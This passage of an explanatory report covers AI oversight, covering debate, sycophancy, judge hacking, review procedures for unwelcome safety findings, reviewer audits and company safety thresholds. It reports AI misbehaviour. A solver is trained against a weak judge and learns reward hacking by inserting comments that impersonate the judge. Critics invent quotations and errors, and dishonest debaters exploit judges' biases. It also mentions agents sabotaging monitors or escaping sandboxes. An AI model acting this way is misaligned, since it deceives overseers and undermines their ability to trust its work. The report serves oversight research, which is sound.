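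Users may nevertheless give developers a reason to keep some sycophancy. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that people can prefer and trust sycophantic advice about their relationships with others. This finding is more relevant to unwelcome conclusions than most research on sycophancy, because someone asking whether they were right to quarrel with a friend has a stake in the answer.

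Sharma and colleagues also tried to make the preference model favor truthful responses by starting each conversation it scored with a request for truthful answers and the assistant's agreement. They generated 4,096 responses to each misconception from a model told to be sycophantic, and kept the one with the highest score. The added request made the chosen responses more truthful, but still much less truthful than those chosen by an ideal scorer that always prefers the truth. On the hardest misconceptions, the chosen response was sycophantic about 75% of the time with the ordinary preference model and 25% with the ideal scorer. The samples evidently included many truthful responses that the preference model scored below sycophantic ones.

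### Why more raters may not help

As with panels of debate judges, collecting more verdicts helps if raters' mistakes are unrelated. When 15 raters are each wrong 20% of the time, the majority is wrong only 0.4% of the time.

A shared bias doesn't cancel out this way. In the example of the flawed product, if one overseer judges the true answer and another judges the false one, the false answer scores higher 30% of the time, the true answer scores higher 15% of the time, and they tie otherwise. With 100 overseers for each answer, the false one scores higher about 99% of the time, because the extra verdicts give the developer a more precise measurement of what overseers like.

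*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, treats systematic human error in training as an unsolved problem. It proposes testing whether developers can reduce such errors by pooling raters' verdicts or giving more weight to confident ones.

### Irving's rule for unreliable judgments

Predictable errors are especially dangerous in debate because the debaters influence which questions people have to answer. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) analyses this problem mathematically. It starts with a verification procedure that breaks a hard question into smaller ones and puts the smallest to a "human oracle", a person or group whose answers the procedure uses. Running the whole procedure would take too many human answers, so a debate examines only the parts in dispute.

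The procedure can handle random errors by repeating a question enough times. If people are consistently wrong about a question, it has to reach the conclusion through different questions. Irving assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones.

Suppose ε is 1%. If a debate ended on a random question, people would answer it wrongly at most one time in 100. But a dishonest debater that had learned where people go wrong could steer every debate towards those questions. For example, if overseers reliably rejected evidence against their own product, a debater defending the product could steer the argument towards the evidence they were most likely to reject.

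Irving's proposed rule applies to debates in which one AI system, Alice, argues that a claim is true and another, Bob, tries to refute it. Bob may choose up to a share ε of all questions and replace the human answers to them with any he likes. If both have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only if she has an argument that survives errors in any set of answers Bob could replace. She will lose if her whole case depends on one human judgment, because Bob can reverse it, but she may win if she can support the claim in several independent ways.

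This rule protects against false acceptances because Bob can replace a step in Alice's argument with the right answer if people wrongly agree with it. Alice can't do the same when they wrongly reject a true step and has to argue for her conclusion another way, so the rule may make false rejections more common.

It therefore matters which claim Alice defends. If she argues that a model is dangerous, Bob can overwrite some of the human answers that support the warning, but if she argues that it is safe, he can overwrite the answers in which overseers were too hopeful. A developer worried about dismissing unwelcome warnings should have Alice argue that the model is safe. At the Challenger meeting, the engineers instead had to prove that a launch was dangerous.

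Bob can't list every question whose human answer he wants to overwrite, because the list would be far too long. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate begins. When a question comes up, Cliff decides whether to overwrite the human answer and is then reset. He is also tested on randomly sampled questions to check that he doesn't overwrite too many. Cliff would have to work out his strategy in advance, which Irving thinks could be very hard.

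It is also unclear what "all questions" covers. People might incorrectly answer only 1% of the questions they normally encounter but most of the strange ones that trained debaters raise. Developers can observe which questions arise in debates, but they would still have to assume that people answer nearly all of those correctly.

Wei Dai, a cryptographer, asked in a comment how anyone could measure ε when many important questions have no known answers to check against. Dai also doubted that many true claims would survive the rule, because the human judgments relevant to one claim may be such a tiny fraction of all possible questions that Bob could overwrite them all. Measuring ε over the questions that debates reach would make this harder for Bob but would not remove the problem.

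Irving replied with two ways to choose ε. For some questions, developers could pay larger, more expert teams to spend more time on better answers, and see how often the ordinary answers differ from theirs. They could also raise ε until the system stops making useful progress, then lower it slightly. Irving admitted that this second option "isn't amazing".

Neither approach solves the problem of unwelcome conclusions. A larger team from the same company may share the original overseers' hopes, so the comparison would miss the errors those hopes cause. Tuning for progress shows how much protection a developer can add while still making progress, which may be less than it needs. The proposal remains theoretical, and Irving is unsure how well it would work for debaters with limited computing power.

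### Judge hacking and juries

Researchers call it judge hacking when an AI system learns to exploit its judge's beliefs or biases. Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026), as described by Carro and colleagues, argue that judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries might make this harder. They also predict that a larger jury won't help if its members share a bias.

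The mathematics supports that prediction. *SLMJury* (2026) gives a formula for how much a jury's error varies:

variance = ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (*K* − 1)ρ] / *K*

Here ε is each judge's error rate, *K* is the number of judges and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If the errors are unrelated, a jury of nine has one ninth of a single judge's variance. If ρ is 0.5, it has five ninths of that variance, and no jury, however large, can get below half. When the researchers tested juries of three strong AI judges, the best jury was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best judge alone.

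Carro and colleagues also found that AI judges who disagreed with the rest of their jury sometimes gave in during discussion. In seven-member juries made up of copies of one model, judges in the minority abandoned a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong answer 8.6% of the time. In juries that mixed different models and identities, they abandoned a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong answer 27.8% of the time. Mixed juries were therefore better at keeping correct dissent. But the debaters in this experiment had not trained against the jury, and a debater that had might find an error that all the judges share.

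### Does debate training reward the truth?

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way to train models, but most later experiments used models that had not been trained this way. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was an early exception. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues ran a larger test in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). Reward hacking is when a model earns a high reward without doing the task properly, and RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

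The researchers at Google DeepMind trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each solution eight times, and the solver's reward was the share of favourable verdicts. In the debate version, a copy of the stronger model criticised each solution before the judge ruled, and its reward was 1 minus the solver's. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

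Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It learned to claim authority and to insert comments that impersonated the judge. Almost a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained these comments. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

Debate prevented most of this. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. More importantly, accuracy then stayed near its peak. Developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training, so they need a method whose accuracy doesn't fall if they train for too long.

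Training also taught the critic to make judges reject correct solutions. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote long criticisms and soon won on almost every problem. Nearly two thirds of the solver's answers were right at the start of training. If its accuracy was similar in those early runs, the judge must have been rejecting most correct solutions. Limiting criticisms to 50 to 150 words restored the balance between critic and solver, but may have kept the critic from explaining subtle mistakes.

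Instructions to be honest didn't prevent this behaviour. The researchers told some critics to confirm correct solutions but rewarded them more for winning. Late in training, these critics rarely conceded. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, the critic invented quotations and errors. Giving the solver a chance to reply made the weakened judge more reliable.

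Wells and colleagues (2026), whose experiment Kenton and colleagues describe, also found that critics misled the judge with spurious objections, but the solver still became more accurate. This is possible because the solver learns from the difference in reward between correct and wrong answers. If a harsh critic gets a judge to reject 80% of correct solutions and 95% of wrong ones, a correct solution still earns four times as much reward on average.

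Kenton and colleagues also rewarded a critic for persuading the judge of the correct verdict on a solution, whether the solution was right or wrong, but the critic improved only slowly. The same model learned to classify solutions accurately when trained to do so directly, so lack of ability wasn't the main obstacle. The researchers suggest that the judge was stubborn or its feedback too noisy. An AI system may therefore recognise the truth long before it can persuade a judge to accept it.

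Stronger judges would probably be harder to exploit, but they too make predictable errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that one of the more accurate AI judges it tested still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers appeared in the opposite order. Rhetoric also swayed the human judges who read Liu and colleagues' detective debates, whether or not it supported the right side.

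### What if the judge has a stake in the answer?

Kenton and colleagues showed by experiment that training can teach a model to exploit a judge's errors. Their judge assessed answers to mathematics problems, none of which was unwelcome, so its errors had nothing to do with unwelcome conclusions. It is plausible to infer that a model would learn to exploit an overseer's wishes in the same way, because the training algorithm responds to any error that affects the reward.

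Developers have trained models on judgments from people with some stake in the answers. OpenAI used ratings from ChatGPT's users to train the sycophantic GPT-4o update, and some of those users were presumably rating answers about their own ideas and conduct. But OpenAI made other changes in the same update, and its account doesn't separate ratings of welcome and unwelcome answers. To isolate the effect of a stake, researchers would have to train two copies of a model on judgments of the same answers, using judgments from people with a stake for one copy and from equally qualified outsiders for the other.

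Existing evidence gives a rough idea of when an overseer's stake in the answer would matter. In Thaler's experiment with political news, participants gave a message about 1.45 times higher odds of being true when it was welcome. Suppose a stake has the same effect on an overseer's odds of accepting an answer. If overseers with no stake accept 80% of true answers and 30% of false ones, the odds of acceptance are 9.3 times as high for a true answer as for a false one. If the false answer were the welcome one, a bias of 1.45 would reduce this ratio to 6.4, so overseers would still accept the true answer more often.

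When a question is so hard that overseers with no stake in it accept 54% of true answers and 46% of false ones, the odds of acceptance are only 1.38 times as high for true answers as for false ones. The same bias would then make a welcome false answer earn more reward than an unwelcome true one. If this extrapolation holds, even a modest preference for one conclusion could lead training to reward false answers on the questions that overseers are least able to check.

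## Which review procedures make a true finding harder to dismiss?

A useful review procedure helps reviewers accept more true findings without accepting many more false ones. Researchers have tested several such procedures, mostly in medicine and psychology. The reviewers in these tests rarely had a reason to dislike the finding, so the results mainly concern rejections caused by disagreement, habit or haste.

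### A second look when the AI disagrees

One procedure has reviewers reconsider when the AI disagrees with them. In PRAIM, the German study reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists first read each mammogram without seeing any warning from the AI. If a radiologist judged it normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious, the software showed an alert, marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to accept or reject the suggestion.

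The AI rated 3,959 of the 260,739 mammograms in the AI group (1.5%) as highly suspicious. Radiologists saw an alert for 2,233 of these and accepted 1,077 (48%). The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, 12% of all the cancers found in the group. According to PRAIM, screening would otherwise have missed these cancers, although a second radiologist also read each mammogram and might have caught some of them.

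The other 337 recalled women had further tests but no cancer diagnosis. Of the 204 cancers, 61 were confined to the milk ducts, and some of those might never have become dangerous. Even so, the AI group's recall rate was no higher than the control group's (37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000 women, after adjustment). The alerts may not be the only reason, because the software also labelled many mammograms as normal, which may have discouraged unnecessary recalls.

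Radiologists accepted 204 alerts that led to a cancer diagnosis. They rejected another 1,156, and the investigators have not yet reported how many of those women had cancer. If 1% did, radiologists rejected about 12 correct alerts, or roughly 5% of all correct alerts. If 5% did, they rejected about 22% of correct alerts.

Radiologists could also avoid the alerts. Some used the AI software for mammograms it had labelled normal, then switched to another program for the rest, partly because the AI software lacked a zoom feature they wanted. In the control group, the AI rated another 3,140 mammograms as highly suspicious, but no alert appeared because neither radiologist had used the AI software for the final report.

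Other screening services reveal the AI's result only after the human readers have made their final decision. If the AI recommends recalling a woman whom the readers have cleared, one or more radiologists look again. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this procedure in Aberdeen, and *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) reports one at four sites in Hungary. The table compares both services with PRAIM, using the Hungarian figures from routine use rather than the earlier pilots.

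| | Germany | Aberdeen | Hungary |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the alert appears | After one radiologist's reading | After the final human decision | After the final human decision |
| Share of women with an alert to review | 0.9% | 12.4% | 7.4% |
| Alerts reviewed | 2,233 | 1,345 | 1,186 |
| Recalls that followed | 541 (24%) | 55 (4%) | 48 (4%) |
| Cancers found | 204 | 11 | 11 |
| Share of recalled women without cancer | 62% | 80% | 77% |

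The German alerts led to the detection of about ten times as many cancers per alert as those in Aberdeen and Hungary. This ratio is not a fair comparison of the procedures, because the German alerts covered only the most suspicious mammograms and appeared before a second radiologist's reading could take effect. In Aberdeen and Hungary, two people had already found the easier cancers before the alerts appeared.

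The Aberdeen results include direct evidence that a second look can reverse a mistaken dismissal. Four of the 11 extra cancers were in women whom arbitrators had already discussed and cleared. But reviewers spent no more than 30 seconds on 63% of the alerts. They recalled fewer than 1% of those women, compared with 5 of the 16 women whose mammograms they studied for two to five minutes. They may have dismissed some alerts too quickly, or the harmless cases may have been easy to recognise. In 54% of dismissals, their reason was that the area looked the same on an earlier mammogram.

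Having people review flagged cases can also undo much of what an AI system adds. In the British study where AI replaced the second radiologist, doctors found cancer in 371 women only after the original screening. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* gives percentages which imply that the first radiologist or the AI had flagged 124 of these women. Arbitrators upheld 31 of those flags and dismissed the other 75%. When both readers were human, they had flagged 51 of the women, and arbitrators upheld 21 of those flags.

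Some of these dismissals were reasonable because the AI had flagged the wrong part of the breast. Arbitration also spared about 3,900 healthy women a recall. Another reviewer therefore helps only if they can tell which flags are correct.

### Judging the method before seeing the result

In PRAIM, radiologists gave their own opinion of a mammogram before they saw any AI warning about it, although they could already see which mammograms the AI had labelled normal. Forensic scientists developed a stricter version of this procedure after experiments showed that background information can change experts' conclusions.

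In 2006 the psychologist Itiel Dror and two colleagues gave each of five fingerprint experts a pair of prints that the same expert had declared a match about five years earlier. The researchers falsely told them it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched after the 2004 Madrid train bombings, then asked them to ignore this and judge only the prints. Three now said the prints didn't match, one couldn't decide, and one still called them a match. If the original matches were right, the false story had led most of these experts to reject a correct conclusion they had reached themselves.

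Sequential unmasking controls when an examiner learns each piece of information. The examiner studies the print from the crime scene and records its features and how clear they are before seeing the suspect's print. Information about the rest of the case, such as a confession, comes last or not at all. The examiner may revise the original notes but has to record the change, so a later reviewer can see whether the description of the evidence was changed to match the suspect's print.

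Scientific journals can also have methods judged before results are known, by publishing registered reports. Reviewers assess a study's question and methods before the researchers collect any data, and the journal promises to publish the results whatever they are. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Researchers may choose registered reports for riskier ideas, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the review procedure. But Mahoney's referees, who rated the same methods lower when they disliked the result, could not have done so if they had rated the methods before seeing it.

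An AI company could ask its managers to approve a red team's test before the team runs it. Anthropic, for example, objected that many of Apollo's tests told Claude to pursue a goal at all costs. If Anthropic's staff had raised this objection before seeing the results, nobody could have suspected them of looking for an excuse, and Apollo could have added a version with ordinary instructions. No experiment seems to have tested this kind of prior approval on AI developers.

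Reviewers who judge the method before seeing the result lose a useful clue, since a very surprising result sometimes indicates a mistake. Journals partly make up for this by checking the finished study against the approved plan. A company would likewise need to check that the red team ran the test properly, and could limit objections at that stage to faults in how the team ran it.

Companies could also hide which model a finding concerns, so that reviewers are less likely to know whether it would delay a colleague's product, which has no bearing on whether the finding is true. Employees may still recognise their own model from its style or task. The Strasbourg experiment suggests that companies should be careful about what else they hide, because radiologists corrected more of the AI's mistakes when they knew that an AI system had made the first reading. A monitor's past accuracy, for example,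 should stay visible because reviewers can use it to judge an alert.

### Asking what the opposite result would have meant

Reviewers who already know the result can still imagine a different one. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) tested this with the same kind of death-penalty studies that Lord and Lepper had used in 1979. The researchers told some participants to be as objective and unbiased as possible. They told others to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had reached the opposite conclusion.

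In a death-penalty experiment by Lord and colleagues, the instruction to be unbiased had little effect, but people who considered the opposite no longer favoured the study they agreed with. Considering the opposite led to a similar improvement in a second experiment, in which people tested their impression of someone's personality. The two experiments had only 150 participants in total, and the first concerned people's prior opinions as much as their wishes.

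The technique has also helped experts. *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler and Strack, 2000) reports an experiment in which experts estimated the value of a used car after hearing a suggested price. Their estimates moved towards that price, but less so when they first gave reasons why it might be wrong. The experts had no stake in the answer, so the result concerns a first impression rather than an unwelcome conclusion.

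Asking people for more reasons can backfire. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) told people how a historical war had ended and asked them to list ways it could have ended differently. Listing two ways reduced hindsight bias, but listing ten increased it, apparently because people took the difficulty of finding ten as a sign that the actual outcome had been inevitable. A company that required staff to list ten ways a red team's finding might be right could therefore make them more confident that it was wrong.

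Considering the opposite could also increase false acceptances by making people ignore legitimate doubts. In the earlier example, an overseer thinks there is a 5% chance of a serious flaw and an even chance that the red team is careless. A report of a flaw should raise the first estimate to about 10%. If the overseer decides that doubting the team is unfair and assumes the team is competent, the estimate rises to 30% instead. Overseers can avoid this by writing down how reliable they think the team is before they see its report.

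### Alerts that people can't easily skip

Exercises in fair-mindedness don't help if the reviewer never reads the alert. Hospitals have tried to solve this problem by showing fewer alerts, separating serious alerts from minor ones, asking clinicians for a reason when they override an alert, and blocking the order that triggered it.

Raising the threshold for an alert can remove many alerts while missing few cancers. Ng and colleagues calculated what would have happened in Hungary if the AI had flagged only the cases it rated more suspicious. Radiologists would have reviewed 457 alerts instead of 1,186 and still found 10 of the 11 extra cancers. The share of alerts leading to a cancer diagnosis would have risen from 0.9% to 2.2%. One woman's cancer would have gone undetected at that point, so the hospital would have to decide whether the radiologists' time would do more good elsewhere.

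A threshold chosen on old data may not stay suitable. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for Google's AI system mainly from mammograms taken years earlier, then ran it silently at two London screening services. In the first weeks it flagged 11% and 12% of women, more than twice as many as the first human readers. The researchers had to raise the thresholds to bring the rate closer to the intended one. If the system had been in live use, radiologists might have learned to distrust it within a fortnight because of a setting that the developers could easily correct.

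Paterno and colleagues (2009) studied two hospitals that used the same drug-interaction alerts but displayed them differently. One hospital sorted them into three tiers, blocking orders that triggered the most serious alerts, interrupting clinicians for moderate ones and displaying minor ones without interrupting. Clinicians there accepted 29% of moderate alerts, compared with 10% at the other hospital. They accepted all of the most serious alerts, compared with 34%, but they could not override those. The hospitals may have differed in other ways, and the researchers measured how often clinicians complied, not how often they were right.

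Requiring people to respond to a warning doesn't always make them more likely to act on it. In a randomised trial published in 2010, Strom and colleagues required clinicians to respond to a warning about combining the blood thinner warfarin with anti-inflammatory painkillers. These clinicians changed their orders after 25% of alerts, while those who received an ordinary passive warning did so after 28%.

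Asking reviewers for a written reason that colleagues can read may work better. In a 2016 trial at 47 American medical practices, Meeker and colleagues asked some clinicians to justify prescribing antibiotics for illnesses that antibiotics don't help, and the justification appeared in the patient's record. Unnecessary prescribing fell from 23% to 5% in this group and from 24% to 13% in the control group. The clinicians knew before they decided that they would have to explain themselves. Accountability also worked best in the experiments Kunda reviewed when people knew about it before deciding.

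Strom and colleagues also tested a much more forceful alert at two Philadelphia hospitals in 2006 and 2007. It appeared when a clinician tried to prescribe warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can make warfarin's effect dangerously strong. Half of the 1,981 clinicians got this alert, which was nearly a "hard stop" and made it very difficult to continue with the order. The others got the hospital's standard procedure.

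Clinicians responded as desired, by not reordering the drug within ten minutes, to 111 of 194 nearly hard stop alerts (57%) and 20 of 148 standard alerts (14%). At the standard alerts' rate, 194 alerts would have produced about 26 desired responses, so the nearly hard stop added about 85. It also delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports delays of up to three days. The university's review board ended the trial early, although Penn Medicine reported that the delays harmed none of the patients.

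That is roughly one known delay for every 21 extra changes. Whether that was worthwhile depends on how many of those changes prevented serious bleeding, which the trial didn't measure. The desired response was also an imperfect measure of good judgment, since it was wrong for the four patients. With its ten-minute limit, the trial could also have counted some clinicians as following the alert when they merely reordered the drug later, as many physicians in Seoul did.

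For an AI company, a hard stop would mean automatically pausing an agent until someone resolved the alert. The disruption would depend heavily on the monitor's accuracy. With the example monitor from earlier, the company would pause 22 harmless tasks for each one that contained a real problem. With a monitor that raised a tenth as many false alarms, it would pause about two. Hard stops are therefore easier to justify for alerts that are usually right, or for the few kinds of incident where even a short delay in responding could be disastrous.

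### Evidence that a machine can check

Every procedure described so far relies on a person's judgment of the evidence. Mathematicians can now leave much of that judgment to a computer by writing a formal proof. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively at the level of the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a language for writing such proofs and a program for checking them.

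On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. Mathematicians had good reason to doubt it at first, since people had announced many failed proofs of the hypothesis before. But the next day, Lean's developers and users certified the proof as correct.

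Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists the four things they confirmed:

- The formal statement of the hypothesis was right. Experts had already examined it, because it was part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.
- The code compiled without errors. Dozens of people reported the same result.
- The theorem at the end of the proof was exactly that statement. Two independent programs compared them.
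- The proof was valid. Several independently written checkers accepted it.

The third check matters because a valid proof can prove the wrong statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. The obvious way to write the theorem in Lean makes it false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. OpenAI had released 290 theorems with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code didn't state the main theorem of the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that the code passed the checker might have accepted more than the code proved.

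The checking program can also contain mistakes. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers that year, which raised the worry that an AI system might exploit a bug instead of proving a theorem. Breitner had not seen one do so unless asked. He had just written a checker with a formal proof that it could not accept a false proof, and the mathematicians used it alongside others. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that one independent checker checked the whole proof in less than 28 minutes.

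A reviewer who distrusted the AI, or hoped the proof was wrong, could run the same programs and would get the same answer. They could still dispute the formal statement, but the statement is much shorter than the proof. But the Riemann case doesn't show how people react to an unwelcome result, because most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis and wanted a proof.

The statement of a theorem can itself be hard to check. According to Xena, the formal classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's writer had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the important ones. Reviewers' opinions would matter much more for this theorem than they did for the Riemann hypothesis.

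Most safety findings are hard to state formally. To prove in Lean, a proof checker, that an agent tried to sabotage its monitor, someone would have to define sabotage mathematically, and people who dislike the finding could reject the definition. The proof would also need facts about what the agent did and why, which no checker can establish by logic alone. A prediction that a model will behave badly after release also depends on how millions of people will use the model.

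Developers can formalise some narrower claims about software. Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, translated cryptographic code into Lean, and AI systems then proved that the code met its specification. Because Lean checked every proof, the engineers did not have to trust the AI systems that wrote the proofs, though they still had to trust the specification and the translation.

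When a proof is about a model of some software, engineers often need separate tests to check that the real software matches the model. According to Lean's website, Amazon Web Services uses Lean to verify Cedar, its language for deciding who may access what. Its engineers prove security properties of a model of Cedar, then run the model and the real code on the same inputs to see whether they agree. Although the proof covers every possible input to the model, the tests check for agreement only on the inputs the engineers try.

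Many safety findings can be demonstrated even when they can't be proved. If a red team reports that an agent can escape from a restricted environment, a sceptical manager can watch it happen again. curl's maintainers could likewise check a reported bug by running a reproducer. A demonstration shows that a fault exists but not how often it will cause trouble, so someone who dislikes the finding can still call the problem unrealistic.

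Companies would make a serious mistake if they required a proof or working demonstration for every finding. A reviewer who applied that rule would rarely accept a false finding, but would dismiss every correct warning that nobody could yet prove or reproduce. Challenger's engineers faced this kind of standard when they could not prove that the motor would fail.

### Testing the reviewers themselves

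An organisation won't know whether any of these procedures works unless it measures how often its reviewers dismiss true findings. It can plant findings it knows to be true among the ones under review, as airports insert images of fictitious weapons into baggage X-rays. If reviewers reject 20 of 100 planted findings, their estimated false-rejection rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 13% to 29%.

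Planting findings can also change how people review. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to search cluttered images for a tool. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when one image in a hundred did. If a company added 100 planted findings to the example monitor's 2,088 alerts, 90 of which are true, the share of true alerts would rise from 4% to 9%. This may make reviewers more attentive, in which case the company would underestimate how many true findings they missed before the test began.

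The organisation can also have someone else re-examine a random sample of dismissed findings. Suppose reviewers have dismissed 4,000 alerts, and auditors re-examine 200 chosen at random and find that 6 were valid. That is 3% of the sample, so about 120 of the 4,000 were probably valid. The estimate is imprecise because it rests on only six cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.1% to 6.4%, or about 45 to 255 alerts. If the auditors examined 800 and found 24 valid, the best estimate would still be 120, but the interval would shrink to roughly 80 to 175.

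The company also needs to know how many true alerts its reviewers accepted. If they accepted 280, they dismissed 120 of 400 true alerts, a false-rejection rate of 30%. If they accepted 2,000, the rate would be under 6%. Both rates are uncertain because they rely on the 200-alert sample, which in the first case is compatible with any rate from about 14% to 48%.

A small error rate among the auditors can distort the estimate of how many valid alerts the reviewers missed. If auditors wrongly call 1% of invalid alerts valid, they would mark about two alerts in a sample of 200 as valid even if the reviewers had made no mistakes. If they marked six as valid, only about four would be real, and the estimate would fall from 120 missed alerts to about 80. A second auditor should therefore confirm the few alerts that change the estimate most.

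A simple random sample may contain few of the dismissals that matter most. If 400 of the 4,000 concern a model the company is about to release, a sample of 200 will include about 20. The company could instead examine 100 of those 400 and 100 of the other 3,600. If 5 of the first 100 and 2 of the second were valid, it would estimate that reviewers had dismissed 20 valid alerts about the new model and 72 about everything else.

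A difference between five and two could easily arise by chance, so it doesn't show that reviewers were protecting the new model. Even a reliable difference might mean only that the new model had more real problems. To test whether reviewers reject findings because they dislike them, the company would need to compare false-rejection rates, or send reviewers the same evidence with different models named as the cause. One advantage of dismissal audits over planted findings is that they include real alerts about products reviewers may want to protect.

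Auditors also have to separate true findings that a reviewer could have recognised as true from those the reviewer could not. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) looked back at mammograms from 119 Swiss women who developed cancer between screenings. Radiologists could see signs of cancer in 37 of the mammograms, or 31%. The other 82 showed nothing a radiologist could have been expected to notice.

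The company can reduce hindsight bias among its auditors by mixing dismissed alerts with accepted ones and hiding the original verdicts. It should also use some outside auditors, who are less likely to share the reviewers' hopes.

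## What can bind an institution to act on warnings it dislikes?

A careful review can establish that a finding is true, but someone still has to decide how much it matters. If the people deciding would have to delay their own product over a serious finding, they can accept every fact in the report and still call the problem minor.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. In an experiment, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) randomly selected some plants and assigned them auditors at random, paid those auditors from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under the old system often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants they audited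 then polluted less.

This is unusually direct evidence about unwelcome findings, since a plant could be penalized if its audit showed too much pollution. But the auditors probably knew the truth and misreported it, which differs from sincerely misjudging evidence. The researchers also made several changes at once, so we can't tell which mattered most.

Suppose an AI company's red team reports, a week before launch, that a new model made a mistake and hid it in 20 of 1,000 test tasks, or 2% (95% confidence interval about 1.2% to 3.1%). The managers accept the count, but they could still object that the tasks were unusually hard or that the previous model was no better, and either objection might be right.

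### Thresholds fixed in advance

If a company decides which test result would stop a launch before it runs the test, its managers can't pick a standard to suit the result. Anthropic took this approach in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to pause the training of more powerful models if safety measures fell behind.

Anthropic has since loosened parts of the policy. On May 14, 2025, eight days before it released the first model to need a stricter level of security, it narrowed that level to exclude theft by employees who already had access to systems that process the model's weights. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) went further in February. It dropped the promise to pause regardless of what competitors did, and presented some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry.

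A company may discover that an early rule was impractical, so a revision isn't proof of bias. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* argues that honesty about constraints is better than retaining commitments the company won't follow, but raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. A company could make such revisions more credible by applying a looser rule only to models it hasn't yet tested.

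Anthropic also rewrote a threshold for how much AI speeds up AI research as its models approached it. The October 2024 version required two years' worth of progress in one year, based on the average pace between early 2018 and early 2024. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the July 2026 version, which requires progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, with AI a plausible cause. The fastest rate in a period can't be lower than the average, so the new baseline alone would make the threshold harder to reach. However, the older version measured progress in effective computing power and the newer one measures it in overall capabilities, so it isn't certain that the new threshold is harder to reach overall.

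In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said a figure above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators.

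In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic later wrote in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the review, thinks Anthropic had already met it.

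A number fixed in advance can't settle such a dispute by itself, because the rule would also need to state how sure the company must be that the number has been reached. If an estimate of 1.97 had a standard error of 0.3 (an invented figure), there would be a 46% chance that the true value was at least 2. None of this shows that Anthropic wanted the lower answer, since its chief executive was publicly warning about the acceleration by September.

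OpenAI kept at least one threshold in place after a model reached it. Its 2025 framework defined a "Critical" level of hacking ability, at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, announced that Astra had reached this level and described the level in much the same terms. But the classification did not forbid a release. The *Preparedness Framework* requires OpenAI to add safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders may reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

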